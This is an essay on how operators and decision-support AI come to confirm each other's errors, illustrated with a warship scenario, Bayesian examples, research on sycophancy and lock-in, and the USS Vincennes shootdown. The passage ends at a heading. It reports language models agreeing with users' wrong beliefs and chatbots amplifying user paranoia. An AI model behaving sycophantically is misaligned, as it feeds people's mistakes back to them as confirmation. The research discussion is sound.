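# How human operators and AI systems come to share and reinforce the same error in high-stakes work

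## How a person and a machine can confirm each other's mistake

Air-defence crews, physicians, detectives and intelligence analysts do much of their work with decision-support systems, software that gathers, ranks or interprets information for a person who makes the decision. Part of the case for pairing people with software is that each will catch the other's mistakes, but sometimes they arrive at a shared error, a false judgement that both the person and the machine's output express. Their agreement then makes the person surer of it. One way this happens is through a closed loop of belief, in which a person and a machine each use the other's output as support for a belief while no new outside evidence enters. It is enough that the person's belief changes what goes into the machine and that the output then leans the same way; the machine need not hold beliefs in any human sense.

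In an invented case, a watch officer on an anchored warship sees a small boat approaching on the radar after dark. A briefing that afternoon warned of attacks by small boats, and the officer suspects one. The ship has a threat classifier, a program that scores nearby vessels from 0 to 100 for their resemblance to known threats. The officer requests a comparison with a library of attack craft but not one with the local fishing fleet, and the classifier returns a score of 55. The officer logs the boat as a suspected attack craft. The classifier uses operators' log entries as inputs, so this entry raises the score to 78 at the next update. The officer then tells the captain that the system agrees.

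In those two minutes the boat has held its course and speed. Nobody has pointed a camera at it or called it by radio, either of which might have produced independent evidence, that is, information whose errors do not come from the same source as the information already in hand. The captain hears of two sources, but there is only one hunch, and it has gone round once. (Treating such overlapping information as if it were independent is known as correlation neglect.)

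### How a suspicion gets into the machine and back out

The officer's suspicion influenced the classifier through a query and then through a label. Queries have this effect in everyday web searches too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites research in which people searched the web for the health risks of caffeine, or its benefits, rather than its effects. The search engine returned matching pages, and the searchers did not notice that their wording had skewed the results. Choosing a sensor has a similar effect, since a camera pointed at one boat records nothing about the others.

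Labels matter wherever software reads an operator's notes as data. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, point out that some systems carry information forward from one moment to the next, so entering the same input again can increase its weight. An officer who logs one suspicion three times may move the score three times. Operators can also influence a system through its thresholds. Lowering the score at which an alarm sounds produces more alarms from the same stretch of sea. With a chatbot, the prompt can serve as both query and label.

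Training data and archives reinforce errors more slowly. If last year's officers labeled doubtful boats as hostile, a classifier trained on those labels will rate similar boats as likely hostile this year. If the database keeps the alarms but drops the records of boats that proved harmless, later searches won't find the counterexamples.

The machine influences the person in turn through how its output is presented. A ranked list draws attention to whatever is at the top. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Stated confidence can also mislead. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), the engineer David Woods observed that the likelihood scores of diagnostic programs usually supported only a rank order, but were often displayed as though the distances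 between them meant something. The officer's 78 may have the same weakness. It is higher than 55, but nobody can say how much the danger has grown.

Silence can also persuade. Had the classifier shown nothing at all, the officer might have taken the blank screen as clearance.

### Automation bias, confirmation bias and sycophancy

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output over one's own checks or contrary evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that it usually results in errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, or errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, people follow a system's cues, or its lack of cues, without looking at contrary evidence they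 could easily find. In the strong form, they know of the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. In either form, the officer treats the output as authoritative when it comes back.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and believe evidence that fits what one already believes. It can affect both what the officer asks and which answers the officer trusts. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experimental studies, note that the bias can lead users to rely too much on models that share their views and too little on models that might correct them. They also discuss an experiment in which physicians made a diagnosis before seeing the machine's opinion. When the two matched, the physicians tended to become complacent about the machine afterwards, so agreement can weaken later checks as well as the current one.

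The machine's part in this is sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with its user or to give the answer the user seems to want. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy from politeness, since a model can be courteous about a false premise without endorsing it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates "regressive" sycophancy, where a user's objection turns a right answer into a wrong one, from "progressive" sycophancy, where the objection turns a wrong answer into a right one. Batista and Griffiths cite tests from 2025 in which users simply stated an opinion, in the form "I believe the answer is X", and models agreed with a wrong answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average across seven model families. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used only questions the models had shown they could answer, and found that a wrong opinion spread over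 several rounds of conversation overturned more answers than a single statement did.

A log entry that feeds the score of the officer's classifier has the same effect as sycophancy, even though the classifier has no conversational habit of agreeing. Loops of this kind were possible long before chatbots.

### Four situations that look alike

A person and a machine can make the same error without having reinforced it in each other. Accounts of accidents tend not to distinguish between four situations that differ in who influenced whom.

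In one-way deference, the machine makes an error by itself and the person adopts it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Nothing suggests that the investigators' suspicions produced the false figures; people believed the figures despite substantial evidence against them. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured something similar across 3,957 test items. Committees of three raters, working alone, were right on 36.7 per cent of the items that an AI model got wrong. Other committees, who were shown three candidate answers from a version of that model, were right on only 20.6 per cent of the same items. Accuracy over all items was almost the same (62.5 against 61.7 per cent), so an overall score would not have shown the drop. The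 comparison is observational and does not establish that the assistance caused the drop, though deference is the obvious reading.

Conversely, in one-way imposition, the person's belief determines how they interpret the data, and the machine's output does little to form that belief. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which participants used algorithmic scores to help them decide on teachers' contracts. Participants were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when a Dutch teacher had a similar score. In air defence, an important form of imposition is scenario fulfilment, in which people unconsciously fit incoming data to the situation they expect.

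In mutual reliance, the person works as if the machine had done the checking, while the machine's designers count on the person to do it. In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the car's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The design required an attentive driver, but Kahn and colleagues report that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. Neither changed what the other detected on the road. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense, a news site, that an inattentive person in such a role supplies only "the illusion of human judgment". Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar problem in office work, "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep authorising an AI agent's steps stop reading what they authorise. They warn that poor oversight can then feed back into the training of later models. At that point, mutual reliance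 may begin to turn into a loop.

In two-way amplification, a person's belief shapes the system's output, the output strengthens the belief, and the person brings the stronger belief to the next exchange. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) call this "bidirectional belief amplification" in *Technological folie à deux*. They simulated 300 ten-turn conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played users of varying paranoia and another played the chatbot, and found that paranoia on either side raised paranoia on the other. Because no people took part, the simulation is weak evidence about human behaviour, though it is good evidence about how that model adapts to what it reads.

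Two questions help to tell these patterns apart: would the output have been different if the person had believed something else, and would the person have believed something else if the output had been different? In deference, the output would have been the same whatever the person believed, while in imposition the person would have believed the same thing whatever the output was. To claim amplification, the answer to both questions must be yes within the same episode. The sign of mutual reliance is instead a check that each side left to the other. The cases from air defence, nuclear warning, criminal identification, military targeting, medicine and chatbot use can be sorted this way, though the surviving records do not always allow a firm answer.

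### Person and machine as one system

The idea that an operator and a machine can't be understood separately is older than modern AI. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods set it out in *Cognitive systems engineering* (1983, reprinted 1999). They and their followers treat operator and machine as one "joint cognitive system" and study how well the whole performs. In *Cognitive systems*, a review of Hollnagel and Woods's two later books, Bade (2008) identifies "co-agency" as the mark of such a system, rather than interaction between separate components. Bade also stresses their view that people actively search for information rather than merely respond to what a display presents.

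Woods's 1985 article analyses a hypothetical computer consultant of a kind that engineers were then under pressure to build. The person gathers data for the program, the program works out a solution, and the person then filters out bad answers. Because the same person gathers the data and filters the answers, a suspicion that guides the first task will probably guide the second too. As a safeguard, Woods considered having the person work out a separate answer and compare the two. He noted that this makes the design redundant rather than diverse, and he left open which would be more reliable. He also asked whether a machine that offers its own solution would broaden the person's search for alternatives, or narrow it and make a fixation worse.

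However, an analyst who takes the joint-system view and looks only at overall performance can miss which way influence runs between operator and machine, and so miss the difference between deference and amplification. Larwood and colleagues avoid this by drawing the operator's and the machine's decision cycles side by side and marking the direction of influence at each point of contact before asking how that contact might fail.

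### Does the loop explain anything that automation bias does not?

A sceptic will say that in most alleged loops a machine was wrong and a person believed it, and that calling this a loop explains nothing more. The figures from Shi and colleagues can be explained without one. Where human belief did play a part, confirmation bias may account for it. Romeo and Conti discuss three studies, one with 124 police officers, in which people mostly accepted advice that fitted what they already believed. They are not persuaded that this rules out automation bias, since radiologists elsewhere followed advice they claimed to rate poorly. But neither explanation requires a loop as a third mechanism.

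The objection seems to me right about many cases and wrong as a general claim.

A person influenced by automation bias should end up with the machine's error, whereas someone in a feedback loop should become more convinced of their own initial error. The loop can have this effect even if everything the machine supplies is true.

Batista and Griffiths show how. Suppose a user has some evidence d₀ and on the strength of it gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). The user picks one hypothesis, h\*, according to those probabilities and tells it to a chatbot. An unbiased source would reply with an observation from the world. A sycophantic one replies with an example d₁ drawn from p(d | h\*), the sort of example one would expect if h\* were true. The user, unaware of this, applies Bayes' rule as though d₁ came from the world. Averaged over the hypotheses the user might have named and the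 examples that might come back, the result is

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

On average, the exchange does not bring the user closer to the truth. Yet an individual user who keeps receiving examples drawn from p(d | h\*) becomes steadily more confident in h\*. The argument requires only that the user be mistaken about where the examples come from, not that the user have confirmation bias.

In one experiment, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 with an AI model's help. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In one condition, the model was instructed to offer triples that fitted both the participant's guess and the true rule, such as 8-10-12, so the examples contained no false information. Only 8.4 per cent of these participants found the rule, against 29.5 per cent of those who saw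 even-number triples chosen without regard to their guess. With the model's ordinary behaviour, the figure was 5.9 per cent. When the triples were chosen to contradict the guess, only 14.1 per cent found the rule, which was not significantly different from the confirming condition. The participants did trust the model too much, but the error they kept was their own original guess.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal model to isolate the effect of people's influence on the machine. One AI system and N − 1 users estimate an unknown quantity, and each keeps taking noisy measurements. The AI also adds in each user's reported belief with weight λ₁, and each user adds in the AI's with weight λ₂. The users assume that the AI's report is independent of their own, so they count their own beliefs twice. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, the estimates converge on the truth.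 If it is greater than 1, they almost surely do not, because the double-counted confidence grows faster than the evidence from new measurements. If λ₁ is zero, so that influence runs only from machine to person, the estimates converge on the truth however much the person trusts the machine.

The condition is hard to meet with one operator and one machine, because λ₁λ₂ must exceed 1, which requires at least one side to give the other's report more weight than its own. The model also assumes that measurement errors are random and average out. A machine with a constant fault would mislead a deferential operator without any loop, which is the sceptic's case. A number game and a theorem cannot establish how often loops occur on a ship's bridge or in a hospital. Deference remains the simpler explanation for any particular accident until there is evidence in the record that the operator's belief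 changed the machine's output.

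## Why agreement can add confidence without adding evidence

Agreement between two sources adds evidence only if they could have erred separately. This holds whether or not the operator has influenced the AI system. If a watch officer and a threat classifier both react to the same radar track, they will probably agree whether the boat is hostile or harmless. The captain then learns almost nothing from their agreement that the officer had not already learned from the track.

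### One cue counted three times

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to follow in odds. A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1:9. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose that one in ten of the small boats that approach the ship after dark is a threat, and that threats are six times as likely as harmless boats to hold a steady course towards the ship. An officer who sees a steady course should raise the odds of a threat from 1:9 to 6:9, or 40 per cent. If the classifier then flags the boat because of the same steady course, the probability should stay at 40 per cent, because the flag adds no new evidence. But if the officer treats the flag as independent evidence and multiplies by six again, the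 odds become 36:9, or 80 per cent. If the officer also counts a restatement, such as a colleague reading the score aloud, the odds become 216:9, or 96 per cent.

| What the officer counts | Odds of a threat | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1:9 | 10% |
| The steady course (×6) | 6:9 | 40% |
| The steady course again, from the classifier (×6) | 36:9 | 80% |
| The steady course a third time (×6) | 216:9 | 96% |
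| The steady course once (×6) and a truly new cue (×2) | 12:9 | 57% |

In the last row, the classifier adds new evidence. Suppose it detects that the boat's identification transponder is off, which is twice as common among threats as among other boats. Within each group, whether the transponder is off is unrelated to the boat's course. The correct odds of a threat are then 12:9, a probability of about 57 per cent.

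In practice, a classifier seldom reports the new cue separately. It gives one verdict based on both cues, with a likelihood ratio of 12. An officer who multiplies by the full 12 arrives at 72:9, or 89 per cent. To reach 57 per cent, the officer has to divide out the factor of six already counted, which requires knowing that the verdict includes it. Engineers who merge data from several sensors have fusion rules for this. The shared factor of six is the information overlap, the part of the machine's information that the person already has, and correlation neglect is the error of counting it twice.

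*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much the value of agreement can depend on whether the evidence overlaps. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a physician and an AI system each catch 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. After one flag, the probability of disease is only 6.5 per cent. If a second flag comes from independent evidence, the probability rises to 83.1 per cent, so the agreement deserves a great deal of weight. But if the AI merely reread the physician's evidence in the physician's way, the probability stays at 6.5 per cent, even though the two flags look the same as in the independent case.

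### Estimates that err together

Many machine outputs are estimates of a quantity, such as a range or a dose. Take two unbiased estimates, each with variance s², whose errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is

¼(s² + s² + 2rs²) = s²(1 + r)/2.

If two estimates each have error variance s² and their errors have correlation r, the error variance of their average is s²(1 + r)/2. This equals s²/2 only when r is zero. When r is 0.8, the variance is 0.9s², but someone who assumed the errors were independent would calculate 0.5s². If each estimate of a boat's range has a typical error of 100 metres, the average has a typical error of about 95 metres, but that person would believe it was about 71.

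Adding more sources of the same kind hardly helps. If each estimate has variance s² and each pair has correlation r = 0.8, the average of n estimates has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which is 0.82s² for ten estimates and never falls below 0.8s².

Averaging is still the best way to combine two equally good estimates, so the person's best guess of the range is sound and only the claimed precision is wrong. The error is worse in the odds example, because there the repeated cue outweighed other evidence, namely that nine boats in ten are harmless.

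### The value of new information and the penalty for misuse

Amin and colleagues, a group at MIT and Northwestern University, published their framework in February 2026. It is pure theory, with no data. Its central theorem splits the benefit of AI assistance into two parts:

L(human alone) − L(human with AI) = v(A | H) − E[L(δ\*, δ̂)].

L is the expected loss, or how bad errors are on average. The first term on the right, v(A | H), is the value of the AI's new information. It measures how much the AI's signal A would reduce the loss of an ideal reasoner who already had the human's information H. The second term is a penalty for misuse, measured as the average distance between δ\*, the decision an ideal reasoner would make with both signals, and δ̂, the decision the person makes. The equation holds for squared error and a family of similar measures, and it assumes that a person working alone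 makes the best possible use of what they know.

An ideal reasoner can always ignore a useless signal, so the first term is never negative. If assistance makes someone perform worse, the cause must be how they used it. The theorem also explains why an AI system's benchmark score is a poor guide to its value as an assistant, because an expert gains little from a system that excels at what the expert already knows.

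To model correlation neglect, Amin and colleagues imagine a large pool of small cues, some known to the person and some to the AI. The overlap coefficient λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. They measure each source's strength by its precision, the reciprocal of its variance.

Their formulas show that a weak and largely redundant machine can make a person less accurate but more confident. If the prior knowledge and the person each have a precision of 1, the machine has a precision of 0.5, and the overlap is 0.85, the person alone has an expected squared error of 0.500. An ideal reasoner would use the machine to reduce this to 0.496, a gain of 0.004. A person who treats the two sources as independent has an error of 0.536, so the misuse penalty is about 0.040, roughly nine times the gain. Yet that person believes the error has fallen to 0.400.

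When a person neglects correlation completely, even a weak machine helps if the overlap, λ, is below one half. At higher overlaps, the machine does harm until its precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), where τ₀ and τ_H are the precisions of the prior and the person. With both at 1 and an overlap of 0.6, the machine's precision must exceed 0.4 to help. With an overlap above 0.75, the assisted person never does better than both the person alone and the machine alone.

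A stronger machine does not necessarily overlap less with its operator. If a new version draws more cues at random from the same pool, the operator will already know about the same share of them. On the ship, if a better classifier used the same radar, the officer would already know about as large a share of its cues as before, whereas adding a camera would lower that share.

### When a more capable AI makes the team worse

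In November 2026 the same six researchers published a follow-up. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, turned from estimates to yes-or-no decisions and separated two failings that the first paper had put together under misuse. They express evidence as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so that the multiplications of the odds example become additions. The person decides by the sign of

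w_H ℓ_H + w_A ℓ_A,

where ℓ_H is the person's own evidence, ℓ_A is the AI's, and the two w's are the weights the person gives them.

The rule has three parameters. Overlap, λ, is defined as before. Awareness, α̂, is the fraction of that overlap the person recognises, from 0 (complete correlation neglect) to 1 (no neglect). Trust, β̂, multiplies the weight the AI's evidence would otherwise receive, so 1 means no discount and anything lower is under-trust. When awareness is 0, the rule becomes ℓ_H + β̂ℓ_A. The officer who went from 40 to 80 per cent had an awareness of 0 and a trust of 1.

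Under this rule, a more capable AI can make the team less accurate, but only if the overlap is greater than 1 − β̂/2 and the AI is weak compared with the person. Suppose the overlap is 0.9, trust is 1, and the person alone is right 76.0 per cent of the time. According to the paper's formula, adding a very weak AI reduces accuracy, and strengthening the AI reduces it further, to a low of 75.1 per cent when the AI has about 29 per cent as much evidence as the person. Accuracy then rises, passing the person's unaided level when the AI has 80 per cent as much evidence as the person. Once the AI has about 7 per cent more evidence than the person, it is more accurate alone than the team is.

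In this example, accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, so the phrase "better AI, worse team" can make the loss sound larger than it is. The harm to confidence is larger. At the lowest point, someone who believed the sources were independent would expect to be right 78.9 per cent of the time.

Lower trust protects a person when a machine is weak and repeats information they already have, because they give that information less weight when they count it a second time. But when the machine is strong, lower trust makes them underuse good information. Kong and colleagues therefore reject full trust as a universal target for training or interface design.

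### People often trusted the AI too little

Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, a dataset that Chang and colleagues released in 2025. For ChatBench, 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Kong's team used the part in which workers answered alone, stated their confidence, consulted either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. They kept only the cases where the AI had recommended a definite answer, which left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

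AI assistance raised workers' accuracy from 61.2 per cent to 82.4 per cent, but workers gave the AI's evidence only about 0.285 of the weight it should get under the model (95 per cent confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322). Workers paired with GPT-4o were right in 85.1 per cent of 1,160 cases, while GPT-4o alone was right in 88.4 per cent. In 89 of these cases the worker's final answer was wrong although GPT-4o's was right, and the reverse was true in 51. Workers paired with Llama did about as well as Llama alone.

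Kong and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much accuracy would improve if workers better judged when to trust the AI. When worker and AI disagreed, a rule picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92 per cent of disagreements, compared with 70 per cent for the real workers, and raised team accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, to 87.7 per cent. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because they could read Llama's reasoning and reject a bad argument, while the rule used only the worker's confidence and the AI's record. The 2.6-point gain comes from the simulation, and nobody has yet trained real workers to follow such a rule.

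This is the main evidence against assuming that people who work with AI usually trust it too much. It seems to conflict with Shi and colleagues' finding that AI-assisted committees were less accurate where the model was wrong, but both findings can be true. People may give an AI too little weight on average and still give it too much on the questions where it fails, because they can't tell which questions those are.

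Part of the measured under-trust may come from workers not knowing how strong the AI's evidence was. The model assumes that the AI's message conveys this strength, but Kong and colleagues calculated it from the AI's record on each question over up to 50 runs, which the workers never saw. A worker who gave moderate weight to an answer that GPT-4o gets right every time may have been sensibly cautious. However, the estimate is stable across different statistical treatments, ranging only from 0.22 to 0.37.

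The data are much less informative about double counting. One estimation method gives 0.315 for the workers' awareness of overlap, and another gives 1, the maximum. Kong and colleagues can reject complete correlation neglect but cannot say how much neglect remained. Their estimates of the overlap itself also differ. The first method gives 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, while the second gives 0.07 and 0.13, which reverses the order of the two models. They prefer the second method, which puts overlap at about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and roughly zero in moral reasoning. That pattern is plausible, since people and models probably learn mathematics from similar textbook procedures.

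Neither AI made its workers worse. At a trust of 0.285, the model predicts harm only when overlap exceeds about 0.86, far above any of these estimates. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), an article from MIT's news office, gives the danger more prominence. It describes a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as verification of a wrong diagnosis, and suggests an interface that displays the AI's uncertainty and prompts the radiologist to consult other sources. The theory supports this concern, but the evidence comes from low-stakes quiz questions, and Kong and colleagues warn that their estimates may not carry over to medicine.

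Under-trust and double counting can also offset each other. In the earlier example, the classifier's verdict had a likelihood ratio of 12, but the officer had already counted a factor of six from the same evidence. Full trust took the officer to 89 per cent. An officer who ignored the overlap but had a trust of 0.285 would multiply the odds by only 12 to the power 0.285, or about 2.03. That gives 57.5 per cent, almost exactly the right answer. The close match is a coincidence of these numbers, but a campaign to make operators trust their machines more could still expose a habit of double counting that their scepticism had masked.

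### Echoes in a larger group

Both papers from the MIT and Northwestern group deal with a single exchange. In a loop, the exchange repeats, and one machine may serve many people. A theorem by Qiu and colleagues covers any network of people and machines that keep reporting their beliefs to one another, and the convergence condition for one AI and its users is a special case of it.

It represents the network as a trust matrix W, a table with a row and a column for every participant. The entry w_ij is the weight that participant i gives to what participant j reports. Zero means that i ignores j, and 1 means that i takes j's stated precision at face value. In each round participants combine a new measurement with the others' reports, and the precision they claim becomes

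q_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + W q_t.

Here p is the precision each participant has gained from private measurements, and it grows by the same amount every round. The term W q_t is what participants take from one another's reports. Since those reports already contain earlier reports, participants receive the same evidence repeatedly.

The spectral radius of W, written ρ(W), determines what happens to the echo. It is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues, and in the long run it is the factor by which each round multiplies the echo. If it is below 1, echoes fade and every participant's belief converges on the truth with probability 1. If it is above 1, echoes grow geometrically while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate. An echo that grows by 10 per cent a round is nearly 14,000 times its original size after 100 rounds, by which time the measured evidence is only 100 times what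 it was after the first. New measurements then count for almost nothing, and beliefs settle wherever the early ones happened to put them. The theorem states that at least one participant then has zero probability of converging on the truth. (As printed, it uses the symbol for the private average of measurements, which always converges. The proof concerns the belief that participants hold after listening to others.)

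For one AI and 100 people who have no contact with one another, the spectral radius is √(100λ₁λ₂), where λ₁ is again the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI. If both weights are greater than 0.1, the spectral radius is greater than 1 and the whole group locks in, even if each side discounts the other almost tenfold.

Under-trust therefore offers less protection in a crowd than in a pair. If people gave the AI a weight of 0.285, as in the quiz data, the AI would need to give each of them a weight of only about 0.035 for that protection to fail. The comparison is loose because the two models define trust for different tasks, but it suggests that a level of scepticism that suits one operator may be too low for a hundred.

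The risk of lock-in depends heavily on whether the AI adds up its users' confidence or averages it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. Suppose the AI does the same and gives the combined view of all 100 people as much weight as its own. Then λ₁ is 0.01, and lock-in requires λ₂ to be greater than 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Whether a chatbot trained on user feedback is closer to adding or averaging is an empirical question.

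The theorem has other demanding assumptions:

- Participants forget nothing. If a tenth of the echo faded each round, the spectral radius would have to exceed about 1.11.
- Nobody learns the true value from outside or notices that the reports are circular. Fresh measurements do keep arriving, so the loop is not strictly closed, but participants give them less and less relative weight.
- The quantity never changes, and levels of trust stay fixed. An extension of the theorem allows trust to change slowly.

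Qiu and colleagues say that fact-checking works against lock-in, as do AI abilities that do not come from users, but they leave open how strong these effects are.

### How far simulations and chat data support the theorem

Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations of the equations at each of three settings, and the results matched the theorem's predictions. When (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ was 0.9, where N is the number of users plus the AI, the group's estimate moved towards the truth. At 1.0, it still moved towards the truth, but with too much confidence. At 1.1, every run settled on a false value. The simulations confirm the algebra but don't show whether people behave as the equations describe.

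A second set of simulations used language. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions on one of four topics from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that could see the group's opinions. Opinions converged on all four topics, usually near one end of the scale. In one case, the copies began split into two groups and held very similar opinions after 200 rounds.

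These runs only weakly support the theorem. The topics have no agreed true answer, so the runs can show convergence but not convergence on a falsehood. The simulated people also received no new evidence between rounds, unlike the participants in the theorem. The prompts told them the authority was an expert and required them to take an unambiguous stance, which may explain some of the drift to extremes.

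The chat data come from WildChat, which recorded a year of ChatGPT use through another website and contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If models learn from users and then influence them, variety should fall over time, and it should fall faster whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an old one.

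On the study's main measure, variety fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. The results fit the second prediction better, with the trend bending downwards at all three version changes the researchers could test. Looking for a sudden bend is a reasonable method because most other influences change gradually, but anything else that changed at about the same date could also produce one. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after version changes, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07).

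Qiu and colleagues call these findings early-stage evidence. They do not know whether OpenAI trained any of the models on these conversations, and assume only that WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general. A fall in variety is also a much weaker result than lock-in. People may begin to write about fewer things without believing anything false, and nobody checked the users' beliefs against the facts.

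## Air defence: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The plane was an Airbus on a regular flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, but the ship's crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack them. The ship's combat system, Aegis, which connects radar, computers and missiles, recorded the plane climbing from take-off until the first missile hit it.

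The tapes from the Vincennes allow a close comparison between what a machine recorded and what the people using it believed. They are the main evidence in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), often called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. The American military was investigating itself, so its findings about blame should be treated with some caution. The flight data are more trustworthy because testimony from a second ship agrees with them. But the tapes did not record what the captain and his two senior advisers did at their consoles, so nobody can establish what their displays showed.

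### Seven minutes from take-off

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They had been firing at Iranian speedboats since 10:13 local time. Intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. A year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark.

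Flight 655 appeared on the radar 47 nautical miles away at 10:17. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". A standing order required that label for every aircraft leaving Iran, so the label contained no information about this one in particular, but from then on the ship's displays showed it as a presumed enemy.

The identification supervisor looked for the flight in a list of airline departures but missed it. It was due to leave at 9:50 and had left 27 minutes late. In *The Fog of War*, an account from the US Navy's history office, Cox (2018) also blames the darkness of the room and the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai. Airliners often leave late, so not finding the flight on the list was weak evidence that the aircraft wasn't an airliner.

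The most damaging mistake came at about 10:20. Warships query aircraft by radio, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Civil and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The supervisor saw a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14. The airliner had sent only Mode III. The supervisor's equipment listened for replies from one small area at a time, and he had placed that area over the airfield at Bandar Abbas. The area did not move with the aircraft when he selected it, so for almost 90 seconds he was still listening to the airfield while the airliner flew towards the ship. A military aircraft on the ground there may have sent the Mode II reply, as atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

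The information coordinator, who kept the rest of the room up to date, queried the aircraft again and received only Mode III. An F-14 that had just sent a Mode II code should have sent it again, so its absence was evidence that the aircraft was not an F-14, but this changed nobody's mind. In the same minute, another operator typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screens in front of the captain and his advisers.

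That label is the clearest example of a human entry being displayed as if it were new information. No sensor had identified an F-14, but anyone who looked at the display now saw the supervisor's mistake alongside radar data. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote in his endorsement of the Fogarty report that the entry created a "positive, authoritative identification".

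Other information entered into the system came back to the crew less visibly. The large screen showed the airway to Dubai as a single line, although the real corridor was 20 nautical miles wide. The captain, William Rogers, thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre. His air-defence adviser radioed the regional commander that an F-14 was approaching and that the ship intended to fire at 20 nautical miles. The commander agreed, provided that the ship warned the aircraft first. His data link was not working, so he knew only what the Vincennes had told him. The coordinator also told the aircraft carrier Forrestal that the track was an F-14, and the carrier replied that it held the track. The carrier's own radar plane never detected the airliner, so that reply may have been based only on data the Vincennes was sending out.

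The label also affected the warnings. On the military distress frequency, operators addressed the aircraft as "Iranian fighter" and then as "Iranian F-14". A briefing for newly arrived ships had told crews that airliners would not answer on that frequency. On the civil distress frequency, operators called it "unknown aircraft", but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to be listening. Rogers counted the silence as a reason to fire, but it was very weak evidence of an attack because an airliner was likely to stay silent too.

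One officer did stand up and say "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | What the crew were reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | Unknown, assumed enemy |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | Approaching F-14; one officer suggests an airliner |
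| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | An operator mentions a descent, by his own later account |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Captain still receives correct altitudes |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | Rapid descent |

Rogers later recalled 16 considerations behind his decision, but only eight described the aircraft itself. Two of those, the Mode II code and the falling altitude, were false, and some of the others, such as its course towards the ship, fitted an airliner on its way to Dubai. Of the remaining eight considerations, four were reasons to expect an attack from somebody, two concerned what F-14s could do and so mattered only if the aircraft was an F-14, and two were practical limits, such as the impossibility of identifying it by sight.

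### The descent that never happened

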